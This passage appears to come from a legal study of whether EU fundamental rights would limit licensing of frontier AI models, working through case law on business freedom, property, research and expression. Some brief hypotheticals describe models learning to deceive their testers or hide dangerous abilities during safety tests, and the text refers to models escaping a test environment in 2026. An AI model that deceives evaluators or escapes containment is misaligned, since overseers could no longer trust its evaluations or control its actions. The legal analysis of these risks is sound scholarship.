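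A rule that lets an authority refuse to license a frontier model "where the public interest so requires" would have the same weakness. The parallel is imperfect because Greece was restricting freedom of establishment under Article 49 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as well as the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter. The Court may give the EU legislature more room, and has accepted EU laws that leave technical details to later implementing acts. A frontier AI regulation could also leave details to such acts if they were in place before the authority began refusing licences.

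Businesses have also won when a duty was too broad and too costly. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated files, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court held that such an order would not strike a fair balance between copyright and the provider's freedom to conduct a business. Cloud companies could cite this case if enforcing the training licence required them to permanently monitor everything their customers run. The Court also relied on Article 16 when it ruled against Hungary's law on foreign universities in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), although academic freedom was more central.

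### Restrictions under scientific uncertainty

The dangers of frontier models are uncertain, so the most useful cases on the freedom to conduct a business are those in which the science was disputed. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a company of that name that sold electronic cigarettes challenged the EU's 2014 tobacco directive. The directive required the company to notify authorities of each new product six months before launch and to submit annual data on sales and customers. It also limited nicotine to 20 milligrams per millilitre and banned most advertising. Pillbox argued that its products were far less harmful than tobacco and might help smokers to quit.

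The Court applied the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" standard from *Fedesa* and relied on the precautionary principle. Under that principle, the legislature may act before the evidence is complete if studies cannot settle whether a risk exists or how large it is, but real harm to public health remains likely should the risk materialise. A World Health Organization report had identified some health risks and found the evidence on quitting smoking inconclusive. The Court held that this was enough to justify special rules, even though Pillbox had studies of its own.

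The six-month wait is the most relevant point for a licence. Pillbox argued that the wait would slow innovation, but the Court found this claim insufficiently substantiated and noted that similar or stricter schemes for medicines and medical devices had not prevented innovation. It also rejected common product standards as an alternative, because the legislature had lacked the data to write them. A legislator could make the same argument for licensing frontier models if nobody yet knows how to write a reliable safety standard for them.

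But the judgment also helps developers. Pillbox had called the scheme an authorisation regime, and the Court corrected it, saying that the company only had to notify and wait, which is "significantly less onerous" than needing approval. A challenger to the market licence could propose this as a less restrictive alternative, with the developer notifying the authority six weeks before launch and going ahead unless the authority objected. To defend full licensing, the legislator would have to explain why a developer should need express approval even when the authority has not objected.

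Pillbox's claim under Article 16 concerned the advertising ban. The Court accepted that the ban interfered with the freedom to conduct a business, but the essence of that freedom survived because the company could still make and sell electronic cigarettes. The claim under Article 17 failed for a similar reason, as Pillbox could still use its brand.

Bayer and Syngenta had more to lose because they already held approvals. In 2013, the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides that it suspected of harming bees. The companies could no longer supply them for maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals. Other uses, such as on sugar beet, remained lawful, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court rejected the companies' claims, including those based on the right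 to property and the freedom to conduct a business.

The companies had obtained their approvals under rules that let the Commission review them at any time, so they could not count on keeping them unchanged. The General Court put the burden on the Commission to show that the conditions for approval were no longer met. Under the precautionary principle, however, solid evidence of a risk was enough, and the Commission did not have to prove that the insecticides were killing bee colonies. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in Case C‑499/18 P (2021). A Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence.

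That complaint goes too far, because BASF won in the General Court on the same day that Bayer lost. The Commission had also restricted fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. The court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, reports that the judges annulled most of the fipronil measures because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact. The Commission could act on incomplete science as a precaution, but it still had to compare the costs and benefits.

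Pillbox made a similar argument and lost. The Commission's impact assessment had not covered the electronic cigarette rules that the legislature finally adopted, but the Court held that the assessment did not bind the Parliament and the Council, which had considered scientific evidence and consulted the industry. The Parliament and the Council would therefore have more freedom in adopting a frontier AI regulation than the Commission would have in withdrawing a licence under it. Relying on that freedom would still be risky after *Volker und Markus Schecke*.

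### The dispute over the rank of Article 16

Companies usually lose under Article 16, and scholars disagree about whether they should. Neves rejects the idea that the freedom is a "diminished or functionalised right". Neves and Ferreira Gomes (2023) develop the point in *Winter is Coming*, a short essay on AI. They argue that every fundamental right has limits in practice, so the limits on business freedom do not make it inferior. They also object to treating AI companies as threats by default. For example, they say one could equally describe a group of authors' lawsuit against OpenAI as a conflict between two economic activities, writing books and building language models.

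The opposing view is based on the text and on who benefits. Giubboni (2018), in *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law*, calls *AGET Iraklis* "irretrievably bourgeois" for allowing an employer's freedom to override a law that protected workers from dismissal. Other critics add that the Greek legislature had already balanced the interests, and that a longer list of criteria might not make decisions any more predictable. O'Connor, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, takes a middle position, arguing that writers on employment law have both exaggerated and underplayed the use of Article 16 as a radical tool.

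Gill-Pedro's *Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law* distinguishes freedom as non-interference, which is reduced whenever the state restricts a business, from freedom as non-domination, which is reduced when someone holds arbitrary power over the business. He argues that the text of Article 16 and the case law from before the Charter fit non-domination, but that the Court has moved towards non-interference, with consequences for national democracies.

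His distinction works well for licensing. On the non-domination reading, a company has little to complain about if it knows the tests, the deadline and the grounds for refusal, even if the tests are demanding, but it has a strong complaint if it depends on an official's goodwill, even if the official always says yes. This reading also explains the outcome in *AGET Iraklis* better than a general preference for employers would, since the Court accepted the permission requirement and objected to the authority's open-ended discretion.

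Article 52(1) does not rank rights, as Neves points out, but the Court's case law gives legislatures more latitude under Article 16 than under the rights to privacy or expression. Anyone drafting or challenging a licensing law has to account for this. Courts apply Article 16 fully but review restrictions on it leniently, unless the authority's power is vaguely defined or the company loses practically all control over its decisions.

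### When a licence or a model counts as property

Article 17 of the Charter protects lawfully acquired possessions, including intellectual property. Strasbourg case law on Article 1 of the First Protocol to the Convention guides its interpretation. Both texts distinguish between taking property and regulating its use. A state that takes property must normally pay compensation, while a rule that only regulates its use must strike a fair balance, with compensation as one factor.

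Neither text protects the mere hope of profit. The Court of Justice held in *Sky Österreich* that a possession must have economic value and rest on an established legal position. Sky had no such position because it signed its broadcasting contract in August 2009, some 20 months after the directive on short news reports entered into force. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Events of high interest, exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) criticises this reasoning as a "logical inversion" because Sky was challenging the legality of a limit on its property, and the Court treated that limit as proof that Sky had no property.

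The criticism is persuasive, but the ruling stands, so timing matters. A developer that trained a model before the frontier regulation existed could argue that it had acquired an asset it was free to sell. One that began training a year after the regulation entered into force would find that much harder to argue. The same reasoning applies to customers. In *Swedish Match* (2004), which upheld the EU's ban on the oral tobacco snus, the Court held that a company has no property right in its market share.

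A licence can become a possession once a business depends on it. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol after finding irregularities in its bookkeeping, and the restaurant closed almost at once. The Strasbourg court held that the economic interests connected with the restaurant were possessions, because the licence was one of the main conditions for running the business and losing it reduced the business's goodwill and value. The court treated the withdrawal as control of use, since the company still had its lease and equipment. The withdrawal was severe, but Sweden had wide discretion in alcohol policy, so the court found no breach of the right to property.

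The company did win on its right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the Convention, because Swedish law had given it no way to challenge the withdrawal in court.

*Megadat.com v Moldova* (2008) had the opposite outcome on property. Megadat.com, the largest internet provider in Moldova, lost its business when the regulator invalidated its licences because the company had not notified it of a change of address in time. The court again treated the licences as possessions and their invalidation as control of use. But it found the penalty disproportionate to a formal mistake that had harmed nobody, especially as the regulator had been more lenient with other companies in a similar position.

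The two cases suggest how a court would assess the withdrawal of a frontier licence. If a developer lost its licence for concealing a serious safety failure, its position would resemble that of the Swedish restaurant, provided it could challenge the withdrawal in court. A developer that lost its licence for sending a routine report a week late could rely on *Megadat.com* if its competitors had received only reminders for the same lapse.

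Refusing a first licence is different because the applicant has only plans to lose. It might still have a "legitimate expectation", which the Strasbourg court also protects, if the law entitles it to a licence once it meets fixed conditions and it has clearly met them. A law under which the authority "may" grant a licence creates no such expectation. Precise criteria therefore protect the law against a challenge under Article 16, but they also strengthen an applicant's property claim, which legislators may not want.

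The model and the chips are property regardless of any licence. Forbidding their owner to sell the model or to use the chips for a large training run is control of use. Ordering the deletion of a model's weights would look like deprivation, but the state might still not owe compensation. In *Handyside*, which concerned a book for schoolchildren, the Strasbourg court accepted the destruction of the seized copies because states may destroy things that a court has lawfully found illicit and dangerous to the general interest.

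### The burden in figures

A company that complains about cost needs evidence. Pillbox argued that waiting would harm innovation, but failed to support the claim. Developers rarely publish what they spend on the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society organisations in 15 sessions and held a workshop with 15 participants. Companies reported high compliance costs, longer development times and sceptical investors, and the study found a disproportionate burden on smaller firms. But a small qualitative study cannot establish an average cost, and the interviews took place in September and October 2025, only weeks after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

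In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that an average high-risk AI system costing €170,000 would incur €6,000 to €7,000 in compliance costs and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, that is about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The estimates did not cover frontier models, which cost several hundred times as much, so this percentage is only a rough point of comparison.

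In the running example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips described earlier. The table is based on the assumptions that chips rent for €2 an hour and that the new model would add €20 million a month to the developer's profit in the EU, beyond what its older model already earns there.

| Item | Further assumption | Cost | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
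| Final training run | None | €139 million | 100% |
| Evaluation and documentation | 30 specialists for a year at €200,000 each, plus €4 million for outside testers | €10 million | 7% |
| 30-day wait for a training licence | All 30,000 rented chips stand idle | €43 million | 31% |
| Six-week wait for a market licence | The lost profit is never recovered | €28 million | 20% |
| Six-month wait for a market licence | The lost profit is never recovered | €120 million | 86% |

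On these assumptions, waiting costs far more than paperwork. The difference is even larger if we count only the costs that licensing adds. The AI Act already requires providers to evaluate and document models with systemic risk, so they would spend most of the €10 million even without a licensing requirement, but they would not face the delay.

The delay figures are upper estimates, because a developer that knows the date of a decision can use its chips for other work, and some customers will buy the model six weeks later. The burden of a delay also depends on how long the model stays competitive. If a successor replaces it after a year, a six-week wait uses up 12% of its commercial life and a six-month wait uses up half. An electronic cigarette may sell for many years, so the Court's acceptance of a six-month wait in *Pillbox 38* is weak support for the same wait here.

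The financial burden is also uneven. Ten million euros is 1% of a billion-euro training budget, but could stop a newcomer from entering the market. Businesses that build on the model also face losses. If 5,000 of them each lost €10,000 during the six weeks, their combined loss would be €50 million, more than the developer's. They would struggle to claim property in a product they had never received, but an assessment under Article 16 should still include their losses.

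### Applying the case law to the running example

The market licence would probably survive a challenge under Article 16 if it had a short deadline and precise grounds for refusal. A cost of €28 million is significant, but within what the Court has accepted for consumer and health protection. The developer's best argument would be that notification with a waiting period protects the public equally well. That argument is fairly strong for a model that runs only on the provider's servers. A company whose model was already on sale when the law took effect would also have a property claim, which a transitional period could largely answer.

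The training licence affects a decision at the centre of the developer's business, as the Greek law did. It also restricts the use of chips that the developer owns or has rented, possibly for a model that it never intends to sell. A 30-day wait could cost more than a delayed launch, and a wait with no deadline could make investment in European data centres unattractive. The essence of the freedom would remain intact, since developers could still train smaller models without permission and larger ones with it. The legislator would have to show why the danger begins during training. Without that evidence, a court could accept the market licence but reject the training licence as unnecessary.

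The capability limit is the heaviest burden because no permission can lift it. Under the electronic cigarette rules, by contrast, a manufacturer that wanted to exceed the nicotine limit could apply under the rules for medicines or medical devices. But a court would be unlikely to find that the capability limit affected the essence of Article 16, because the snus ban shows that the EU may exclude a whole product from the market, and a developer could still sell every model below the limit. The court would look closely at how the law defined dangerous ability, because a company that could not tell whether its next model was lawful might have to stop well short of the limit. Owners of existing models above the limit would have the best property claims, though probably for a fair transition and not for the full market value.

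The publication limit has little effect on a company that sells access to models and keeps the weights secret anyway. A company that releases weights and earns money from hosting or support could lose its main way of reaching customers. It would still own the model and could sell access to it, and in *Pillbox 38* the Court of Justice found that a comparable remaining freedom was enough to preserve the essence of both rights. A volunteer who earns nothing from a release has no real claim under Article 16. The more serious objections to this measure rest on the freedoms of science and expression.

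## Freedom of scientific research

Under Article 13 of the Charter, "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". The right has limits despite this absolute-sounding wording. According to the official explanation, it derives from the freedoms of thought and expression, must be exercised with respect for human dignity, and may be subject to the restrictions that Article 10 of the Convention permits for expression. A legislator may therefore restrict research if the restriction meets the conditions of Article 52(1). But Article 13 lacks Article 16's reference to "Union law and national laws", which would invite lenient review.

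According to Kosta and Müller-Elmau (2026), judges, scholars and EU institutions paid almost no attention to Article 13 until a dispute over a university in Budapest, which the Court of Justice decided in 2020. Any prediction of how courts would treat a frontier AI licence under Article 13 therefore rests on a handful of judgments, and one of the most useful comes from a national court.

The Convention has no article on science, so the Strasbourg court protects researchers under Article 10, which covers receiving and imparting "information and ideas". In *Sorguç v Turkey* (2009), which concerned a lecturer who had criticised academic appointments, the court described academic freedom as the freedom to express opinions about one's institution and to distribute knowledge. Both are forms of speech, so Article 10 easily covers a scientific paper. It fits an experiment such as a training run less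 well, because the run communicates nothing until someone reports the result. A researcher who objects to the training licence therefore has a firmer basis in the Charter than in the Convention.

### Question, method and result

Licensing affects research at different points. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's formula for these points, the freedom of research covers the choice of question, the principles of method, and the evaluation and dissemination of the result. The legal scholar Christian Bickenbach quotes the formula in *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*, an article on genetic engineering.

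Suppose a group's research question is whether models become better at deceiving their testers as they get larger. Its method is to train a series of models, the largest using more than 10^26 operations, and its results are a paper, some code and the models' weights.

The training licence restricts the methods a research group can use, but the group can still pursue its question if there is another way to answer it, for example with smaller models or a frontier model trained by someone else. The publication limit restricts what the group can do with its results. The capability limit can rule out some questions entirely, because scientists cannot study how models above the limit behave if nobody may build one. The market licence hardly affects science, except where researchers want to offer a model for download or are waiting for one to be released so they can study it.

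European law often restricts research methods. A 2010 EU directive, for instance, forbids universities and companies from experimenting on animals unless an authority has approved the project. The law much more rarely requires researchers to get permission before publishing a result, so a legislator who wants to require this will find fewer precedents.

### Conditions that a university could not meet

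The Central European University (CEU) taught in Budapest but was legally based in the state of New York. In 2017, Hungary amended its higher education law to set two conditions that mainly affected the CEU, according to the Berlin research centre SCRIPTS. A foreign university's home country had to have an international agreement with Hungary, and the university had to prove that it provided education in that country. Universities from the European Economic Area were exempt from the first condition. Even institutions that Hungary had already approved had to meet the new requirements, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

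The CEU had never taught or done research in the United States. Juliane Kokott, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union (an adviser who gives an opinion before the judges decide), found that six foreign institutions held licences in Hungary at the time and that only the CEU could not comply. The CEU stopped operating in Hungary, and its new campus in Vienna opened in November 2019.

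The Commission sued Hungary, which defended the treaty condition as protecting public order and preventing deceptive practices. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court rejected this defence because Hungary had not shown in any detail how a foreign university without a treaty would seriously threaten Hungarian society. Szilágyi reports that the Court also found the condition incompatible with the national treatment rule in the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, which protects foreign providers against less favourable treatment. The Court held that both conditions breached Article 13 of the Charter, the freedom to found educational establishments and the freedom to conduct a business.

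The Court read Article 13 as having an institutional dimension, the autonomy of universities, in addition to the individual freedom to express and disseminate research. EUA, the association of European universities, highlights this passage. The Hungarian conditions could deprive a university of the autonomous infrastructure it needs for its work. Renáta Uitz, a law professor at CEU, called the judgment the first major ruling by a European court on the institutional dimension (Verfassungsblog, 2020). She had a personal stake in the case, but Kosta and Müller-Elmau also treat it as a turning point.

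A frontier regulation could repeat Hungary's mistake, for example by granting training licences only to organisations from countries that have an AI safety agreement with the EU. A university from any other country would have to stop its project in Europe, however careful it was, because it could not conclude such an agreement itself. The EU might have a better reason than Hungary had, for example that its inspectors could not check the university's laboratories abroad without an agreement. It would need evidence for this and would have to explain why inspecting the project in Europe was not enough.

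The judgment is less helpful on the hardest problem, which is how to weigh research against a real danger. The Court did not reach that question because Hungary had not established any danger. The timing also limits the judgment's value to researchers. The Court ruled in October 2020, three years after the law changed and almost a year after the Vienna campus opened. A group with a three-year grant would have spent it by the time it won, unless a court suspended the rule in the meantime.

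### A ban on stating a finding

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998) describes a study by Hans Ulrich Hertel, a retired Swiss researcher with a degree in technical sciences and his own laboratory, and Bernard Blanc, a professor in Lausanne. Over two months, they gave eight volunteers raw, conventionally cooked or microwaved food and tested their blood before and after. They reported that the microwaved food caused changes that might resemble the beginning of cancer.

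Hertel sent the paper to the *Journal Franz Weber*, a magazine on health and the environment that printed about 120,000 copies. The magazine published an extract in 1992, in an issue whose cover showed the Grim Reaper reaching for a microwave oven. An association of appliance manufacturers and suppliers sued Hertel for unfair competition. The Swiss courts prohibited him from stating that microwaved food endangered health and caused blood changes that pointed to cancer, and from using images of death in connection with the ovens. He faced prison if he disobeyed. The courts stressed that he remained free to continue his research.

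The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 by six votes to three. It accepted that states need a wide margin of appreciation in commercial matters, but narrowed it here because Hertel was taking part in a debate about public health. He had not chosen the cover, he had worded his conclusions cautiously, and nobody had shown that the article reduced sales. Yet the ban concerned "the very substance of the applicant's views", and his freedom to go on experimenting did not make up for this. The court added that it would be particularly unreasonable to protect only generally accepted ideas where certainty is unlikely.

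Judge Bernhardt dissented because he thought that Hertel's central claim clearly did not withstand scrutiny and that the Strasbourg court should have left the assessment to the Swiss judges. Eight volunteers on a macrobiotic diet are weak evidence, but the majority had good reason not to limit protection to sound research. If it had, judges would have to decide which research is sound before they could decide who may speak about it.

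In March 1999, the Swiss Federal Court narrowed the ban on Hertel's statements about microwave ovens. He still could not use images of death or tell the general public that science had proved the danger without mentioning that opinions differed, but he could otherwise say what he liked about the ovens. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights again and lost. The Court's official summary of this second decision, *Hertel v. Switzerland (dec.)* (2002), describes the remaining restriction as "a minor one" because it no longer substantially affected his ability to put forward his views.

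The comparison with the publication limit is imperfect because Switzerland was protecting sales against a claim that was probably false, while the EU would be protecting lives against a method that works. Protecting lives is a much weightier aim, and the accuracy of the paper increases the danger. The two decisions still help with drafting. If the authority forbids a team to report that a certain training method produces dangerous abilities, it suppresses the substance of the finding, as the first Swiss ban did. If the team may report the finding but must withhold the settings needed to reproduce it, the restriction is closer to the second ban. It is still heavier than that ban, because other scientists need the settings to check the result, whereas having to mention other opinions was almost no burden on Hertel.

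### Restricting research while the risk is unknown

Unlike Hertel's experiments, which nobody claimed were a danger to the public, field experiments with genetically modified plants may themselves cause harm, because the plants can cross with other plants and spread. Germany tightened its Genetic Engineering Act in 2004, and the state government of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the changes. In its outline of the case, *Normenkontrolle GenTG* (2005), the government predicted grave restrictions on research.

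Researchers had to notify a federal register at least three working days before planting a genetically modified organism outdoors. Anyone could look up the plot and its size online. People who grew approved modified crops had to take precautions against their spread, and could be liable if the crops mixed with a neighbour's and made the neighbour's harvest unsaleable. The Act made it easier for neighbours to prove the cause, and several growers could be jointly liable. It also covered plants that arose from accidental crossing. Saxony-Anhalt argued that the liability rules deterred universities so strongly that they could hardly carry out field trials any more.

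The Federal Constitutional Court upheld all the provisions. According to its own summary, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), people can hardly reverse the consequences of genetic engineering or contain modified material after its release. The long-term effects were also still scientifically unsettled. The court held that this uncertainty gave the legislature a "particular duty of care". The legislature also had to protect natural resources for future generations under Article 20a of the Basic Law, the German constitution. The court gave it broad discretion in fulfilling the duty of care. Bickenbach reports that the legislature could assume a "basic risk" without empirical proof that the plants were dangerous.

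In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the duty to supply information to the register affected the freedom of research, but that this effect did "not carry great weight". It reached this view even though the Basic Law protects science without an express limitation clause, which means that only other interests of constitutional rank can justify a restriction. The court found such interests in health, property, occupational freedom and the environment.

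Bickenbach objects that only research can replace guesses about genetic engineering with knowledge, so a law that makes field trials nearly impossible preserves the uncertainty used to justify it. In his view, the state has to justify restrictions on freedom, and the judges reversed this burden in practice by treating risky research as something that might be better left undone. He also criticises them for reviewing the liability rules' effect on science without the usual structured proportionality test.

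His first argument is convincing when a rule ends a line of research. It is weak against a register that requires a few details and three days' notice. The liability rules fall between these two cases, and the strength of his argument against them depends on how many trials they prevented.

In the running example, the argument applies most clearly to the capability limit. A ban on building models above the limit also prevents anyone from testing directly whether the limit is in the right place. A legislator could reply that smaller models provide some evidence and that a society should not learn about an irreversible danger by creating it. The reply would be more persuasive if the law required the authority to review the limit at fixed intervals.

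The irreversibility argument supports controls on releasing a model more strongly than controls on training one. Publishing a model's weights resembles planting in an open field, because the developer cannot get them back, while a training run on an isolated cluster is more like an experiment in a sealed greenhouse. The German Act also regulates work in closed facilities, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a test environment for AI can leak. But the legislator would have to show that training carries a comparable risk of escape, and could not rely only on the reasons for controlling release.

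The judgment offers only indirect support for a licence. It does not bind the Court of Justice, and it concerned registration, precautions and liability. Saxony-Anhalt did not challenge the basic requirement to get a permit for releases, which came from EU law.

### A licence to publish a manuscript

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the best laboratory model for human influenza. At the time, people had caught the virus only from birds. Of the more than 500 people known to have caught it, about 60% had died.

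Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* recounts the dispute that followed when Fouchier submitted the work to the journal *Science*. An American biosecurity advisory board wanted some methodological details removed. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law for that purpose, so they turned to export controls. EU rules require a licence for exporting certain sensitive technology but exempt basic scientific research, and the government maintained that the manuscript needed a licence. Fouchier at first refused to apply, but he gave in and received the licence in 2012. Publishing without one could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

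The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the state, citing the need to stop the spread of biological weapons. On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the state could demand a licence for a manuscript at all, so the Dutch government went too far in believing that the courts had vindicated its approach.

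Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the duty to apply still existed. A scientist who disputed it would have to sue before applying, or after a refusal. Researchers who apply and succeed lose the chance to find out whether they needed to apply, while suing first may delay the paper for years. A frontier AI law could avoid this problem by allowing courts to rule on the duty even after the authority has granted permission.

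The distinction between basic and applied research was also unstable. Fouchier called his work fundamental when he argued for the exemption, but elsewhere described it as a step towards preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. Many AI papers are likewise both basic and applied. A paper on training a model with a tenth of the computation may explain how learning works, but it also shows how to build a model just below the licensing threshold that performs as well as one far above it. With an official list of restricted methods, as in the running example, the authority at least doesn't have to guess the authors' intentions.

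Even with the list, it would be unclear when publication takes place. Fouchier had presented his first results in Malta before anyone demanded a licence, and afterwards he avoided discussing the disputed details. Van der Bruggen doubted that it was practical for scientists to carry export licences to conferences or obtain one for every e-mail. Whoever drafts the publication limit would have to decide whether it covers a talk, a message to a co-author abroad or a draft sent to a reviewer. A wider definition would interfere more with ordinary scientific work before there is a paper to license.

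### Science in a company laboratory

Companies train most frontier models, so it matters whether Article 13 protects their research. The German definition is broad. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2010), the research service of the German parliament, science means any activity that is a serious, planned attempt, in content and form, to establish the truth. Anyone who does such work can claim the freedom. Bickenbach includes industrial researchers, such as seed producers, if they work methodically and have enough independence in deciding the content of their research despite their employer's commercial purpose. The 2010 judgment did not decide whether industrial research is protected, since it confirmed protection "at any rate" for experiments at universities.

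The text of Article 13 supports the broad view because it protects "scientific research" without mentioning where people do it, and deals with academic freedom in a separate sentence. Hertel won his case in Strasbourg even though he had no university post. In practice, excluding companies would also leave much frontier research without protection, since few universities can afford to experiment at the frontier, where a single training run costs about €139 million in the running example.

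On the other side, managers choose a company's research questions with profit in mind and can withhold results that would hurt sales. Research is also supposed to be verifiable, as Bickenbach himself accepts, but a laboratory that keeps its weights and training methods secret gives outsiders little to verify. The institutional freedom in *Commission v Hungary* belongs to universities and depends on their autonomy, which a commercial research department lacks. Article 16 already protects a company's economic interest, so a claim under Article 13 must identify some other loss.

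Classifying the project makes more sense than classifying the employer. If a company team studies why models deceive their testers, follows a research plan and is free to publish embarrassing results, its work is science by any reasonable definition. If the company then trains its next commercial model with a method it has already settled on, the run is mainly production, even though the engineers will learn something from it. Many runs combine research and production. A court could accept that Article 13 applies to such a run but give the scientific part less weight, depending on how much of the knowledge would be shared outside the company.

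This classification affects the standard of review. A developer that can rely only on Article 16 faces case law that is lenient toward public authorities when they restrict business. If it can show that a licence refusal also prevented real research, it can argue for closer scrutiny. A company that has never published its methods would struggle to make that argument against the publication limit.

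### Where the AI Act's research exclusion ends

The European Union's *AI Act* avoids most of these difficulties by excluding research. Under Recital 25, the Act should respect the freedom of science. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, together with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. This second exclusion covers product development in a company as well as science at a university.

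A model that also has a commercial purpose does not qualify for the research exclusion in Article 2(6). Under recital 25, a commercial chatbot remains subject to the Act even when a chemist uses it in the laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes work done before a model is put on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, but the normal duties apply once the company puts the model on the market.

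It is uncertain when the Act applies to publishing a model's weights. Under the Act, a provider makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that posts weights to attract customers probably meets this description. A university group that posts them with a paper probably does not, though this is less clear if an industrial partner paid for the project and plans to use the model.

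A frontier regulation could not simply copy these provisions. Training comes before marketing, so an exclusion like Article 2(8) would exempt all the training that the licence is meant to cover. An exclusion like Article 2(6) would exempt every run with a purely scientific purpose, even though that purpose does not make a dangerous model safer. It would also give developers an incentive to describe their runs as research and find a commercial use later.

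The legislator would therefore have to depart openly from the current approach. A challenger would quote recital 25, in which the Parliament and the Council considered it "necessary" in 2024 to exclude research in order to respect the freedom of science. They can change their position, and could cite the models that escaped from a test environment in 2026. But they would need to explain why this new evidence justifies controls on research itself, and why those controls should extend to universities.

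### How heavy the burden would be

Courts do not sort restrictions on research into fixed grades, but the cases allow a rough scale. The periods in the table are illustrations.

| Burden | Training licence | Publication limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Researchers notify the authority, or wait no more than about 30 days for a decision | Authors publish the finding at once and withhold a few listed details |
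| Moderate | The wait lasts several months, or the authority requires changes to the data or method | Authors wait 90 days, or publish the paper but not the weights |
| Serious | The authority refuses or has no deadline, and no other experiment can answer the question | Authors may not report the finding itself, or cannot tell which work the list covers |

A 30-day wait for a training licence is a light burden on the few academic groups large enough to need one, if they can plan for it. A six-month wait would use up a sixth of a three-year grant, and temporary staff might leave before the training run began.

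Conditions on the research method can be more intrusive than a delay. For example, the authority might allow a training run only if the team removed papers on virology from the training data. This would hardly affect a group studying how models learn languages, but it would change the research question for a group studying how models acquire dangerous biological knowledge.

The burden becomes serious when the authority refuses permission and there is no substitute. Some abilities may appear only in very large models, so small experiments would miss them. Access to a finished model helps a scientist study what it can do, but not when in training it began to deceive its testers. The legislator would reply that these same abilities make the training run dangerous. After the 2010 judgment and *Pillbox 38*, it could expect some latitude in assessing that risk, provided it had evidence of danger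 during training and the authority considered each project's safeguards.

Courts would probably review the publication limit more strictly, as Strasbourg did in Hertel's first case. A duty to ask permission before publishing is also a prior restraint on expression, which courts treat with particular suspicion. The effect of a 90-day wait depends on how researchers publish. Journals often take longer than that to review a paper, so a wait that ran alongside the review might not delay publication. But AI researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them, and a group that had to wait could lose credit for a discovery to a team outside the EU.

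Withholding the weights burdens research in a different way. Other scientists can read the paper, but they cannot examine the model to check the paper's claims. Giving vetted researchers access to the model would reduce this burden. Without such access, the burden is at least moderate, and it is heavier for work whose main result is the model itself.

A licensing authority seriously burdens scientific freedom when it suppresses a research finding. Suppose a team discovers that a common training method causes models to hide dangerous abilities during safety tests. Publishing this would warn developers who use the method, but it would also show malicious developers how to deceive testers. If the authority banned any mention of the discovery, it would suppress a contribution to public debate about safety, and it would have to show why withholding the technical details was not enough. Even if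 it could show this, it might still have to ensure that other developers were warned.

A vague list could do similar damage even if the authority never refused permission. If it covered "methods that may contribute to dangerous capabilities", almost any paper on training large models might qualify. Cautious researchers would ask for permission they did not need or drop the subject, especially if they risked prison, as Fouchier did. Most research in the field would remain unrestricted if the list named specific techniques and the authority updated it as they became widely known.

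## Freedom of expression and freedom of the arts

Article 10 of the Convention and Article 11 of the Charter protect the freedom to hold opinions and to exchange information and ideas. Because the two rights correspond, Strasbourg case law guides the interpretation of both.

A ban on releasing a frontier model is less clearly a restriction on freedom of expression than a ban on printing a pamphlet, because people use models to get work done as well as to communicate. A developer who relies on either article must show that the law restricts information or ideas, or a means of conveying them.

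Neither European court appears to have decided whether any part of an AI model meets that description. The Council of Europe's non-binding *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) records that the Strasbourg court had not ruled on generative AI by March 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed. The note describes the status of AI-assisted expression as "still debated". The best guides are therefore older cases about radio, tax data and file-sharing.

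### Source code

Source code is text that people write and others read, and a programmer can learn a new training method from published code at least as well as from a paper. The Strasbourg court also sets a low threshold for what counts as information. In *Groppera Radio v Switzerland* (1990), the Swiss government doubted that a station's light music and commercials were information or ideas. The court declined to define either term and held that Article 10 covered the broadcasts whatever their content.

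The argument against protection is that code also operates a machine. EU copyright law protects code as expression but not its underlying functionality, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains. Copyright law has a different purpose, however, so it does not settle the meaning of Article 10. In *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001), an American appeals court considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, which a magazine had posted. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

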